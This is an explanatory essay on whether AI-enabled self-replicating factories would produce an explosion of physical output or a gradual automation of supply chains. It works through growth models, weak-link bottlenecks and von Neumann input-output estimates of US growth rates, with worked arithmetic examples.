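# Self-replicating factories: rapid industrial growth or gradual automation of supply chains

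## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A self-replicating factory is a productive system that can make all the machines, buildings, materials and energy needed for a second copy of itself. No single plant comes close to this. The world economy does come close, since it makes all its own machines, but people still do part of the work at almost every stage. If machines could do that part too, the number of workers would no longer limit output, and production could grow as fast as machines could build more machines. Economists, forecasters and writers on robotics disagree about how fast that would be and how long it would take to automate the remaining work.

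One view is that the result would be hypergrowth, with physical output doubling every two years or less, whereas a doubling now takes decades. The other is that the result would be gradual expansion, with engineers automating one production process after another over years or decades and growth depending on their progress.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cause hypergrowth. He uses AGI to mean AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, he notes, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Machines could do skilled work when people controlled them. For example, operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s.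 AGI would supply that control cheaply, so machines could do the work in the factories that make machines. Binder calculates that physical output would then double roughly every year without any new science.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect growth to accelerate, because robot factories would build better robot factories as well as more of them. Their Forethought research note, *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call rough, describes three stages, from AI-directed human labour to nanotechnology. They and Binder also think the rewards would be hard to refuse. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead gives a country four times its rival's production.

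Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about self-driving cars and delivery robots, argues for gradual automation in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his debate with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He expects firms to keep pairing machines with people. A machine bolted to the factory floor can often do most of a job more cheaply than a humanoid robot could do all of it, provided that someone brings it parts and repairs it. It is then more profitable to automate 95 or 99 per cent of the job and hire a person for the rest. Much of what these workers know is tacit knowledge, which workers and firms hold but have never written down.

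Economists who stress bottlenecks reach a similar conclusion with a more general argument. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Even with unlimited amounts of every task but one, output stays finite because the scarce task, the "weak link", limits it. Automation raises growth in their model, but growth explodes only when machines have taken over the last weak links. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the everyday example that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, since a person must still decide what to compute. Dominic Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes such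 bottlenecks.

### Why labour limits growth today

Capital here means the durable things used in production, such as factories, machines, power stations, robots and computer chips. Depreciation is the value that capital loses each year through wear and age. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) gives typical rates of 10 to 20 per cent a year for equipment and 2 to 4 per cent for structures. Reinvestment is the part of output that is used to replace and add to capital instead of being consumed.

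A country could reinvest far more of its output than it does, but it has little reason to, because a new factory needs workers, who can't be manufactured. If the factory hires from the existing workforce, other workplaces lose those workers, and any machines beyond what the workforce can operate would stand idle. So people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, as Binder notes, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out capital.

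Machine labour would change this because a robot is a capital good. It uses much the same parts as a car, and an economy short of robot workers could build more of them. Binder gives the example of a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. Running day and night, it would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This assumes the robot matches a person hour for hour and seldom breaks, and Lee doubts that such a robot is close. A robot that ran for only a week before an elbow motor failed would have done about $5,000 of work, so whether it paid for itself would depend on the cost of the repair.

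### A plant that makes its own equipment

A small example shows how growth rates and doubling times work. Suppose a plant owns equipment worth 100 and uses it to make more equipment of the same kind, worth 80, every year. Wear destroys 10 per cent of the stock a year. Of the 80, then, 10 makes good the wear and 70 enlarges the plant, which gives a growth rate of

0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year.

If each new machine starts work as soon as it comes off the line, the growth compounds continuously, and after *t* years the plant owns equipment worth 100 × e^(0.7*t*). The doubling time at a continuous rate *r* is 0.69/*r* years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), so at a rate of 0.7 the plant doubles in about one year. After five years it is 33 times its original size, and after ten years about 1,100 times.

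The growth rate depends on how much of the output the owners reinvest. If they sell half of it to consumers, the growth rate falls to 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 a year and the doubling time rises to 2.3 years. If they reinvest only an eighth, the new equipment just replaces what wears out and the plant never grows. Delays also slow growth. If none of the new machines started work until the end of the year, the plant would have 170 machines after its first year, compared with 201 with no delay.

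Suppose the equipment also needs operators in proportion to its value, and the town can supply 10 per cent more of them than the plant employs at the start. The plant hires them all in about seven weeks. From then on, it grows only as fast as the town's workforce, however productive its machines are.

The real counterpart to this plant in Forethought's note is US manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the figures are printed as billions in the note, evidently a slip). That is 0.48 of the capital's value each year, which Davidson and Hadshar read as a doubling time of about two years. The formula above gives nearly the same answer, since subtracting 0.1 for wear leaves a rate of 0.38, or a doubling in 1.8 years. They then shorten the estimate to a year or less, mainly because automated factories could run at night and AI could manage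 them better.

The ratio is a rough guide at best. Human workers helped produce the $2.6 trillion, and replacing them with robots would require more capital. The ratio also leaves out the large amounts of capital in the industries that supply factories with steel and electricity. Binder counts that capital using input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other.

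### Full automation and closure

From here on, full automation means production, maintenance and construction without human labour at any step of the supply chain. Cotra's test is whether, if a plague killed everyone, the AI systems and their machines could keep the power stations running, repair what broke, mine quartz and turn it into chips, and keep increasing their own numbers. A factory that runs unattended but needs a technician twice a year fails the test, as does one that uses ore from a mine with human crews.

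Cotra's test requires every part of the supply chain for machines to run without human labor, but it doesn't cover the rest of the economy. An economy can pass with human doctors, lawyers and babysitters, because none of them helps to build machines. Binder makes this point against critics who reason from the cost of human services.

A productive system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can make for itself. The plant in the example had complete closure by assumption. Suppose instead that it must buy chips that make up 5 per cent of each machine's value, and that the supplier can deliver at most ten times what the plant needs at the start. Exponential growth then ends after a little over three years, when the plant reaches ten times its original size, even though it still makes 95 per cent of each machine itself. A small gap in closure doesn't slow growth while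 outside supply is plentiful, but it limits growth once the plant needs more than suppliers can deliver.

High closure requires a large and varied system. A single robot probably could not copy itself, as Forethought points out in its note, but a set of factories might be able to, with each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

A system's degree of automation can differ greatly from its degree of closure. The world economy has complete closure but is only partly automated. A machine shop that runs overnight with nobody in the building may be highly automated but have almost no closure, because it buys its tools, metal and power. Hypergrowth needs both in the same system, so evidence of one is weak evidence for the other.

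### Three quantities

The question "how fast?" runs together three quantities that depend on different facts.

- The growth rate after full automation depends on how much capital each unit of output takes, how quickly the capital wears out, how long construction lasts and how much of the output the owners reinvest.
- The time to reach full automation depends on research, engineering, testing and building in thousands of separate processes.
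- The time before the automated part dominates output depends on how large that part is when it first becomes self-sufficient, how fast it then grows, and how much the rest of the economy invests in it.

Some arithmetic shows how loosely they are connected. If the first fully automated supply chain has 1 per cent of the output of the rest of the economy, and the rest neither grows nor invests in it, the automated chain must grow 100-fold to match the rest. The table gives the number of years from today until it does.

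| Growth rate after full automation | Doubling time | If full automation takes 10 years | If full automation takes 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 a year | 1 year | 17 years | 47 years |
| 0.35 a year | 2 years | 23 years | 53 years |
| 0.07 a year | 10 years | 76 years | 106 years |

If the engineering takes 40 years and the doubling time is one year, both pictures are right at different times, because the new sector would expand gradually for four decades and then overtake the whole of the old economy in about seven years. Knowing that machines could double their number in a year therefore helps very little in predicting whether engineers need ten years or forty to remove the last human workers. Engineers might also finish early, but with an automated chain that needs so much capital that it grows at only 7 per cent a year.

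The assumption of no outside investment is harsh, since existing factories could build the first automated ones. Binder expects that even with heavy investment, total economic output will take several years to double for the first time, because so little automated industry exists at the start.

The two camps disagree mostly about how long full automation will take. Binder writes that today's systems are not close to AGI and that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical labour itself to be automated gradually. Cotra and Lee differ widely on the date (she thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within 10 years, while his median is 50 years), but those forecasts don't cover how fast growth would be afterwards. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* treats the standard forecast of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation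 will not happen. This seems about right for Jones and Tonetti, since growth in their model can explode once no weak links remain. It is too strong as a general rule, because low reinvestment or long construction times could also keep growth slow.

People disagree about how complete the automation has to be. Binder argues that if people must still do one task in 20, workers displaced from the other 19 can move to it, so output can rise twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before labour runs short again. He expects engineers to automate the remaining tasks in the meantime. His twentyfold figure assumes that displaced workers can reach the remaining work and learn to do it. Lee's examples of leftover tasks include repairs at remote mines and work on fibre-optic cable in crawl spaces, which a redundant office worker in another country could not easily take on. How far output could rise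 before labour ran short therefore depends on where the last tasks are and how long they take to learn.

### Why physical output and not GDP

Most economic forecasts concern gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces, adjusted for inflation. Writers on self-replicating industry usually measure physical output instead, such as tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours or numbers of machines. Binder's reason is that automation would greatly change the prices used to calculate GDP. Goods that machines make without human help would become steadily cheaper, and they would count for less in GDP as their share of spending fell.

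The same increase in factory output can raise real GDP by very different amounts, depending on the share of spending that goes to goods. Suppose the output of goods doubles in a year while their price halves, and nothing else in the economy changes. Under the usual method, which averages the results at old and new prices, real GDP rises by about 15 per cent if goods make up a fifth of spending, but by only about 1.5 per cent if they make up a fiftieth.

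Forecasts in the two units can therefore look more opposed than they are. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call GDP growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. They set aside the economy of 2080 or 2100. Their forecast counts against an early start to hypergrowth, since a yearly doubling of physical output across a large part of the economy would be hard to miss even in GDP. It does not cover how fast a fully automated industry could grow once it existed.

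Binder also thinks physical output suits the practical questions better, because military strength and material abundance depend on how much gets built. But physical output is hard to total, because steel, electricity and robots have no natural common unit. If every industry grows at the same rate, any one product can serve as the measure. But industries would grow at different rates during the shift from today's economy, so a claim that "output doubles" would mean little unless it named the product.

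## What growth theory says about machines that build machines

Growth theorists describe an economy with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any amounts of labour and capital. In the most common one, output is proportional to *K*^α × *L*^(1−α), where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and α is about one third. Doubling both capital and labour then doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 per cent (2^(1/3) = 1.26), because the same workers must run twice as many machines. Wear grows in proportion to the number of machines, while output grows more slowly. Without new technology, replacing worn-out machines therefore eventually takes all investment, and growth stops. This is why standard theory attributes long-run growth per person to new ideas.

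### Growth from capital alone

Suppose that machines can do everything workers do. The economy can then build its own labour, so labour doubles whenever capital doubles, and output doubles too. Output becomes proportional to capital:

*Y* = *A* × *K*.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, interpret *A* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If the owners reinvest a share *s* of output and a fraction *d* of the capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate

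*g* = *sA* − *d*.

With *s* = 1, *A* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1, the formula describes the plant that makes its own equipment and grows at 0.7 a year. *A* does not have to rise, so growth continues with unchanged technology. As Binder points out, the usual rule that growth needs new ideas assumes that workers cannot be manufactured.

People would still add some output, so Trammell and Korinek write total output as *AK* + *BL*. If labour contributes 2 units and capital 1, roughly today's proportions, and the machines double every year, output goes from 3 to 4, 6, 10, 18 and 34. It grows by a third in the first year and by almost 90 per cent in the fifth, while labour's share falls from two-thirds to 6 per cent.

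*The limits to explosive growth*, a critical essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, identifies this model, in which the exponent on capital is 1, as the basis of the best-known projections of explosive growth. The exponent is 1 only if no other input is scarce. Land and minerals are scarce to some degree, and Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income at under 5 per cent. If this scarcity means that output rises with capital as *K*^0.95, each machine produces 29 per cent less after ten doublings than at the start. The plant's growth rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.47 a year, which is still a doubling every year and a half. This calculation assumes that machines can substitute for scarce land fairly easily. If they can't, the scarce resource eventually stops growth.

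The cost of machine labour also matters. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate how cheap a digital worker must be for world GDP to grow by 30 per cent a year, their threshold for explosive growth. GDP would then double in 2.6 years, which is a lower bar than hypergrowth. With technology held constant, the hardware and electricity for one digital worker must cost less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is again the share of output reinvested. They estimate the actual cost at $15,000, based on chip prices and a central guess at the computing power of a human brain. At that cost, reinvesting 20 per cent of output is enough. If a brain needs ten times as much computation, the economy would have to reinvest all its output.

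These figures leave out robot bodies and treat wear as negligible. If every digital worker also needed a $30,000 robot, the cost per worker would be $45,000 and the required share would be 43 per cent. So the model gives fast growth for plausible numbers, but not by a wide margin at the prices Erdil and Besiroglu used. They expect the margin to widen as computing gets cheaper.

### Growth that speeds up

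Erdil and Besiroglu then add research to the model. Unlike a machine, an idea can serve any number of factories at once. With the same ideas, doubling all the machines doubles output. If the larger economy also does more research, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

Research also has diminishing returns, since ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for the US economy, which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about a quarter (2^0.32 = 1.25). Doubling both the machines and the research therefore multiplies output by about 2.5. Each machine now produces a quarter more, so the next doubling of capital takes about 80 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three take 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 years, and infinitely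 many doublings would take five years in total.

The illustration ignores wear and assumes that research produces results immediately, but the full model behaves similarly. Its growth is hyperbolic, so output becomes infinite at a definite date. That is physically impossible, so the sensible reading is that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

This result does not require constant returns to machines. If output rises with capital as *K*^β, growth accelerates as long as β + 0.32 is greater than 1, so β only has to exceed 0.68. A resource share of 5 per cent would put β at 0.95, well above that threshold.

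History offers some support for this theory. In Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Tom Davidson describes a similar feedback loop before the late 19th century. More output supported more people, who had more ideas, and growth accelerated. Then birth rates fell as countries grew richer, and extra output stopped producing extra workers. Machine labour would restore the link between output and the number of workers. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the theory's fit with the past moderately strong evidence, though they concede that economists dispute the data for distant centuries.

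They also examine nine objections and judge none of them likely to prevent explosive growth by itself. They think it very unlikely that research will prove too hard, that people's preference for human-made goods will hold growth back, or that fundamental physical limits will bind this century. They take four others more seriously, though they still rate each as unlikely to be decisive:

- Governments could restrict the training or use of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu expect such controls to leak, because the rewards for breaking them would be so large. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers for decades, and smugglers carried the technology abroad anyway.
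- Some input that investment cannot increase, such as land or energy, could run short. From the record of past accelerations alone they would put the chance of such a bottleneck at 40 per cent, but they lower it because current use of land and energy is far below what the Earth offers.
- Automation could take so long that its effects never add up to explosive growth in any one year.
- AI systems could be so unreliable that people must keep supervising them, which would leave a large share of tasks to human workers.

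The objection that automation will be slow applies most directly to gradual expansion. Erdil and Besiroglu note that a 10,000-fold rise in output would not be explosive if it were spread evenly over 80 years, because growth would average 12 per cent a year. They doubt that the transition could last that long, and give 30 to 40 years as the slowest plausible case. Over 35 years, the same rise would require growth of 30 per cent a year, which is their threshold for explosive growth. They also expect growth to come late. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, automating the first ones adds little because the others still limit output, while automating the last ones removes the final limits. Steady automation would then produce decades of modest growth followed by very rapid growth.

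Overall, they estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, given AI that can do most or all economic work. This estimate depends on their judgement about how the objections combine, which cannot be derived from the model. They warn against high confidence either way, partly because the equations have never been tested at growth rates close to these.

### Automating production, research or both

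Machines that build machines are different from AI that does research, which is the subject of much public discussion. Trammell and Korinek compare the two in one framework.

When machines take over only production, the capital-only model applies. If technology (*A*) also improves at a steady rate, the growth rate rises exponentially. But if production also depends on a scarce resource that receives 5 per cent of income, growth settles at 20 times the rate of technical progress. In an economy with a constant workforce where capital receives a third of income, the multiple is 1.5. Technical progress of 1 per cent a year would therefore give growth of 20 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent.

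Trammell and Korinek add that production could become fully automated even if robots never got cheaper. If somebody could build machines that do all work at some price, rising wages would eventually make them worth buying. They don't say when this would happen, but their argument counts against the idea that high costs could preserve human labour permanently.

Automating research alone has a weaker effect if people are still needed for production. Suppose a discovery raises productivity by 1 per cent. Output rises by 1 per cent, which pays for 1 per cent more research machines, and these raise productivity by a further third of 1 per cent. The next round adds a ninth, and so on, for a total of 1.5 per cent. Automated research therefore multiplies each gain by one and a half but does not cause explosive growth. In the long run, growth in output per person still depends on population growth.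 If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, automating research would raise growth per person from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year. Growth would be temporarily faster while capital moved into research.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the returns to research diminish. For the whole economy, productivity has grown about a third as fast as research effort. In semiconductors, it has grown about five times as fast as research effort, and Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that software efficiency has also outpaced the number of researchers. If returns like those held for an automated research sector as a whole, technology could explode even if production still used human labour. But some experiments must wait for the results of others, and extra researchers can't shorten that sequence. Learning may also require data from real production, which accumulates only as fast as the economy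 grows.

If machines do both production and research, growth is hyperbolic for any positive returns to research, as long as resources do not run short. Automated production allows machines to multiply, while automated research would mainly bring automated production sooner and speed up growth afterwards. Trammell and Korinek see little sign of either effect in current economic data. Capital and labour still behave as complements, and US growth has not risen. They add that a research-driven acceleration might come with little warning, so the absence of a trend does not rule one out.

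### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti obtain a much slower path from a model that also allows machines to take over both production and research. They divide production into a large number of tasks and combine them with the formula

*Y* = *Z* × [∫ *Y*ᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) d*i*]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here *Y*ᵢ is the amount done of task *i*, and *Z* stands for improvements that affect all tasks. People or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and when it is 1 or above, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5, close to what most studies find for capital and labour.

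When σ is 0.5 and *Z* is 1, the formula gives the harmonic mean of the tasks, which is also how average speed is calculated for a journey made in stretches of equal length. Someone who walks one of ten such stretches cannot average more than ten times walking speed, however fast they travel the other nine.

Take ten tasks, each done at a level of 1, so that output is also 1. Machines then raise nine of them to 1,000, while the workers on the tenth carry on as before. Output becomes

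10 / (9/1,000 + 1) = 9.9.

Even infinite amounts of the other nine tasks would raise output only to 10, whereas doubling the tenth would nearly double output, to 19.6. The tenth task's share of spending has risen from 10 to 99 per cent, because the other nine now cost almost nothing. Economists call this cost disease, or the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. The activities that improve slowest become relatively expensive and take up a growing share of spending.

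Jones and Tonetti do the same calculation for the real economy. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of GDP, and unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent. They take cognitive work to be a third of GDP. If machines did all of it with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by half, or more than triple with σ at 0.75. The calculation holds everything else fixed, so displaced workers produce nothing and nobody builds extra capital. It therefore estimates only the immediate effect of removing some weak links, not how the economy would grow afterwards.

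For the longer run, Jones and Tonetti calibrate the model to the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023. Official statistics cover output, capital and wages, but no agency records what share of tasks machines perform, so they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and judge when machines took over each. By this measure, the automated share rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. They infer that machines improved at their tasks at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation had stopped at the tasks of 1950, essentially all productivity growth since then would have disappeared. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, at least 45 per cent of that growth would still have disappeared.

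The simulations then extend this process under three assumptions: machines eventually do every task, 3 per cent of tasks stay human for ever, or the human share keeps shrinking without reaching zero. Output per person is 4 per cent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 per cent above it by 2060, and the three paths stay almost identical for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task. If 3 per cent of tasks stay human, growth falls back to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. If the human share keeps shrinking, growth also explodes, but later.

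The explosion is slow because the feedback is modest. Jones and Tonetti calculate the degree of increasing returns as 1.40, where anything above 1 makes growth accelerate without limit. Starting from growth of 1.4 per cent a year, a rough formula puts infinite output at

1 / (0.40 × 0.014) = 178 years.

That number is sensitive to σ. Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.6, with their other parameters unchanged, cuts it to a little over 70 years. They also find that a single 25 per cent improvement in research productivity raises the gain after 20 years from 4 to 22 per cent. They call the paper very preliminary and identify the ChatGPT estimates as its main weakness.

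Low reinvestment also holds growth down in their simulations. They keep investment at 20 per cent of output, start with capital worth three years' output, and assume that 5 per cent of it wears out each year. Under the capital-only formula, growth is then 0.2/3 − 0.05, or 1.7 per cent a year, even with every task automated. An automated economy could reinvest 80 per cent, which would raise growth to 22 per cent.

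The two sides are closer in theory than their forecasts suggest. Once machines do every task, output in Jones and Tonetti's model is proportional to capital, as it is in Trammell and Korinek's. Jones and Tonetti's path is slow mainly because the last tasks take time to automate, and they infer how much time from the pace of the past 70 years. That pace is reasonable evidence about a future in which automation continues much as before, but weaker evidence about AI that could learn most remaining tasks within a few years, since nothing in the data from 1950 to 2023 resembles that.

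Near-term estimates can be lower still. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Binder objects that a laureate's figure of about 1 per cent of GDP over ten years, evidently Acemoglu's, is essentially based on AI staying at its 2023 capabilities. On that assumption, the figure covers what early chatbots and similar tools could add as firms adopted them, and has no bearing on growth in an economy where machines can do all the work.

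Jones and Tonetti give examples of work likely to stay human for decades. Most of them, such as calming a patient with dementia or running a kindergarten, are outside the supply chain for machines. Only one, rewiring a renovated building, resembles work needed to build a factory. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky accepts that automating 99 per cent of the necessary work could have far less effect than automating all of it. He replies that it might be enough to fully automate a few activities, such as making computers, solar panels and robots for mining and manufacturing.

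In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, machines can make machines without human labour, but consumer goods still require it. If capital has an exponent of one third in the production of those goods, and the stock of machines grows at a rate of 0.7 a year, consumption grows at about 0.23 a year. If capital is a poor substitute for labour in making consumer goods, the slow improvement of labour limits growth in consumption, even as the stock of machines keeps growing. Owners might then have less reason to reinvest, unless they wanted the machines for another purpose, such as military strength.

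### The limit set by remaining human work

Weak links inside the supply chain are harder to dismiss. Suppose that each unit of output takes *h* hours of human work, counted from the mine to the finished product, and that the workforce supplies *L* hours a year. However many machines there are, output cannot exceed

*L* / *h*.

If each machine takes 100 hours of human work and the workforce supplies a million hours a year, output can't exceed 10,000 machines a year. Those hours include time spent making decisions as well as manual work. A reply in the online discussion *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* suggests that people will want to keep judging what is worth making even when machines make it.

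With a fixed workforce, this ceiling rises only as fast as *h* falls. By Trammell and Korinek's figure, technology has raised labour productivity by about 2 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution. At that pace, the ceiling doubles every 35 years. To double it every year, engineers would have to halve the remaining human work every year, cutting the 100 hours per machine to six minutes within a decade.

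Binder's reply about one task in 20 implies that the economy would start far below the ceiling. If all tasks take equal time, *h* has already fallen to a twentieth of its old value, which leaves room for his 20-fold rise, or 4.3 doublings. Engineers would have a little over four years to automate the remaining tasks if output doubled every year, or almost nine if it doubled every two years. If they failed, the limit would still apply, and growth would slow to the rate at which they could reduce *h*.

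How far output can rise depends on whether workers can move to the scarce task and whether other tasks can partly substitute for it. In the example with ten tasks, output rose to 9.9 with no workers added to the tenth task. If the workers from the other nine move to it, the tenth task rises to 10 and output to about 92. Erdil and Besiroglu give general formulas for both cases, assuming that the automated tasks become practically free. The table shows the factor by which output can rise.

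| Share of tasks left to people | Fixed recipe, no workers move | Fixed recipe, all move | σ = 0.5, no workers move | σ = 0.5, all move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 5% | 1 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

Binder's 20-fold figure assumes a fixed recipe, which lowers the estimate by ruling out substitution, and complete mobility, which raises it by assuming every displaced worker can do the remaining work. Inside a factory, a fixed recipe is probably closer to the truth than easy substitution, since more steel can't replace a missing safety inspection. With a fixed recipe, the increase in output depends on mobility. If only a quarter of the displaced workers can do the remaining work, output can rise 5.75-fold (2.5 doublings) instead of 20-fold. If a tenth can, it can rise 2.9-fold (1.5 doublings).

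Skill is one obstacle, because a scarce skill that workers cannot acquire acts like a fixed supply of land in Trammell and Korinek's model. The remaining work would also consist of many different jobs, and if production needs these jobs in fixed proportions, the scarcest skill limits output. For example, if electrical maintenance could expand only threefold, output could rise only threefold, even with enough workers to expand every other job 20-fold.

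Training skilled workers also takes time and teachers. If each skilled worker could train one other person in two years, the skilled workforce would double every two years at best. A factory system that needed these workers in proportion to its output couldn't grow faster than that for long, even with millions of willing recruits. Jobs that people learn in a week would cause no such delay, so growth depends heavily on whether the last human tasks are routine or the hardest to learn.

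People can operate some machines remotely, which removes the need to move house but still takes an hour of human work for each hour on the job. For work that must be done on site, people would have to migrate, and many could not or would not.

Two other considerations favour Binder. Wages for the scarce work would rise sharply, so more people would train for it and firms would spend more on automating it. The machine-building sector could also recruit from the rest of the economy. If that sector and its suppliers employed a tenth of the workforce at the start and could recruit everyone else, the same arithmetic would allow it to grow 200-fold, or 7.6 doublings, while people still did one task in 20.

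## How fast an automated economy could grow with present methods

The formula *g* = *sA* − *d* gives the growth rate of a fully automated economy once *A*, the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, is known. *A* depends on how much capital the whole supply chain ties up for each new machine. Economists can work this out from input-output tables, using a method that John von Neumann published in 1937. Binder's figure of roughly one doubling a year comes from applying that method to the United States.

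### What input-output tables record

An input-output table records what each industry buys to produce a dollar of output. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how many dollars of ore, electricity and machining go into a dollar of aluminium, and the column for aircraft shows how much of that aluminium goes into a dollar's worth of aeroplanes. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast industry could mobilise for another war. The Census Bureau surveys American firms every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis takes so long to assemble the answers that the latest full set describes 2017.

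The recipes cover only what an industry uses up during the year. A steelworks also needs furnaces that last for decades, so a growth calculation requires tables showing what buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

### Von Neumann's growth problem

Von Neumann asked how fast an economy can grow if it puts everything it makes back into production. He looked for balanced growth, in which every industry expands at the same rate, so that no input runs short or piles up unused. QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* gives two conditions for a solution: the economy must make every good it uses, which amounts to complete closure, and every industry must use at least one input.

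In the version that Binder uses, *x* lists the yearly output of each industry, and three tables describe the technology. *A* now stands for the table of recipes: the inputs an industry uses up per unit of output. *B* gives the capital it must hold per unit of yearly output, and *D* gives the part of that capital that wears out each year. Whatever output remains after inputs and replacements can enlarge the capital stock:

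(*I* − *A* − *D*)*x* = *rBx*.

*I* is the identity matrix, so *Ix* is total output. The right side is the new capital that all industries need to grow at the rate *r*. If all industries depend on one another, only one value of *r* solves the equation with a positive amount of every good. That value is the maximum growth rate, and the corresponding *x* is the mix of industries that can sustain it.

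An economy with two industries is small enough to solve by hand.

| Needed per unit of yearly output | Machine industry | Energy industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used up | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Energy used up | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Machines held as capital | 1 | 3 |

Suppose that 10 per cent of the machines held as capital wear out each year, and that the economy makes 90 units of machines and 20 of energy. The machine industry uses 18 units of energy and the energy industry uses 2, so energy output exactly covers the need. Of the 90 machines, the two industries use up 11 as inputs. Their capital is 90 + 60 = 150 machines, so another 15 replace wear. That leaves 64 to add to a stock of 150:

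*r* = 64/150 = 0.43 a year.

The economy doubles every 1.6 years. Its energy industry makes less than a fifth of the units produced but holds 40 per cent of the capital. If energy needed twice as much capital per unit, the total stock would be 210 machines. Replacing worn-out machines would use 21 new ones, leaving 58 to add to the stock. The growth rate would fall to 0.28 and the doubling time would rise to 2.5 years, even though the machine industry had not changed. An industry with high capital intensity near the bottom of the supply chain can slow the growth of every industry above it, which is why mining and electricity matter so much in the American figures.

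The solution also determines prices. In the original example, both industries earn the same return on their capital only if a unit of energy costs 1.87 times as much as a unit of machines. That return is 43 per cent a year, the same as the growth rate. QuantEcon gives the general result that the growth factor equals the interest factor. At such high interest rates, owners would find it worthwhile to build quite different things.

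Early attempts to apply the von Neumann model gave unrealistic growth rates. In *Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model*, Hamburger, Thompson and Weil (1966) took tables of what American industries bought from one another in 1919, 1929, 1939 and 1947, and condensed them to nine industries. They found that output could grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.4 each period, which they called unreasonably high. The tables left out the capital that industries held and the labour they employed, so any later calculation has to include both.

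### The calculation for the United States

In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models an economy that uses the production methods of 2017, except that robots and computers do all the work. He combines data on the inputs each of 398 industries needs with official data on capital. To the $27 trillion of buildings and equipment that private firms own, he adds $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, because the firms could not operate without them.

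Growth then depends on how many hours the equipment runs. Binder compares four levels, starting with current utilization. At full production, plants use all their equipment during their existing shifts. At emergency utilization, they run day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, with stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. The theoretical maximum is 168 hours a week with no stops. He expects an automated economy to operate between the last two levels. The table gives the maximum annual growth rate as he adds complications one at a time.

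| Cumulative assumptions | Current | Full production | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing replace labour | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining needs twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital starts work after a lag | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

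At emergency utilization, the doubling time rises from 0.8 to 1.2 years if owners reinvest all output and to 2.2 years if people consume part of it.

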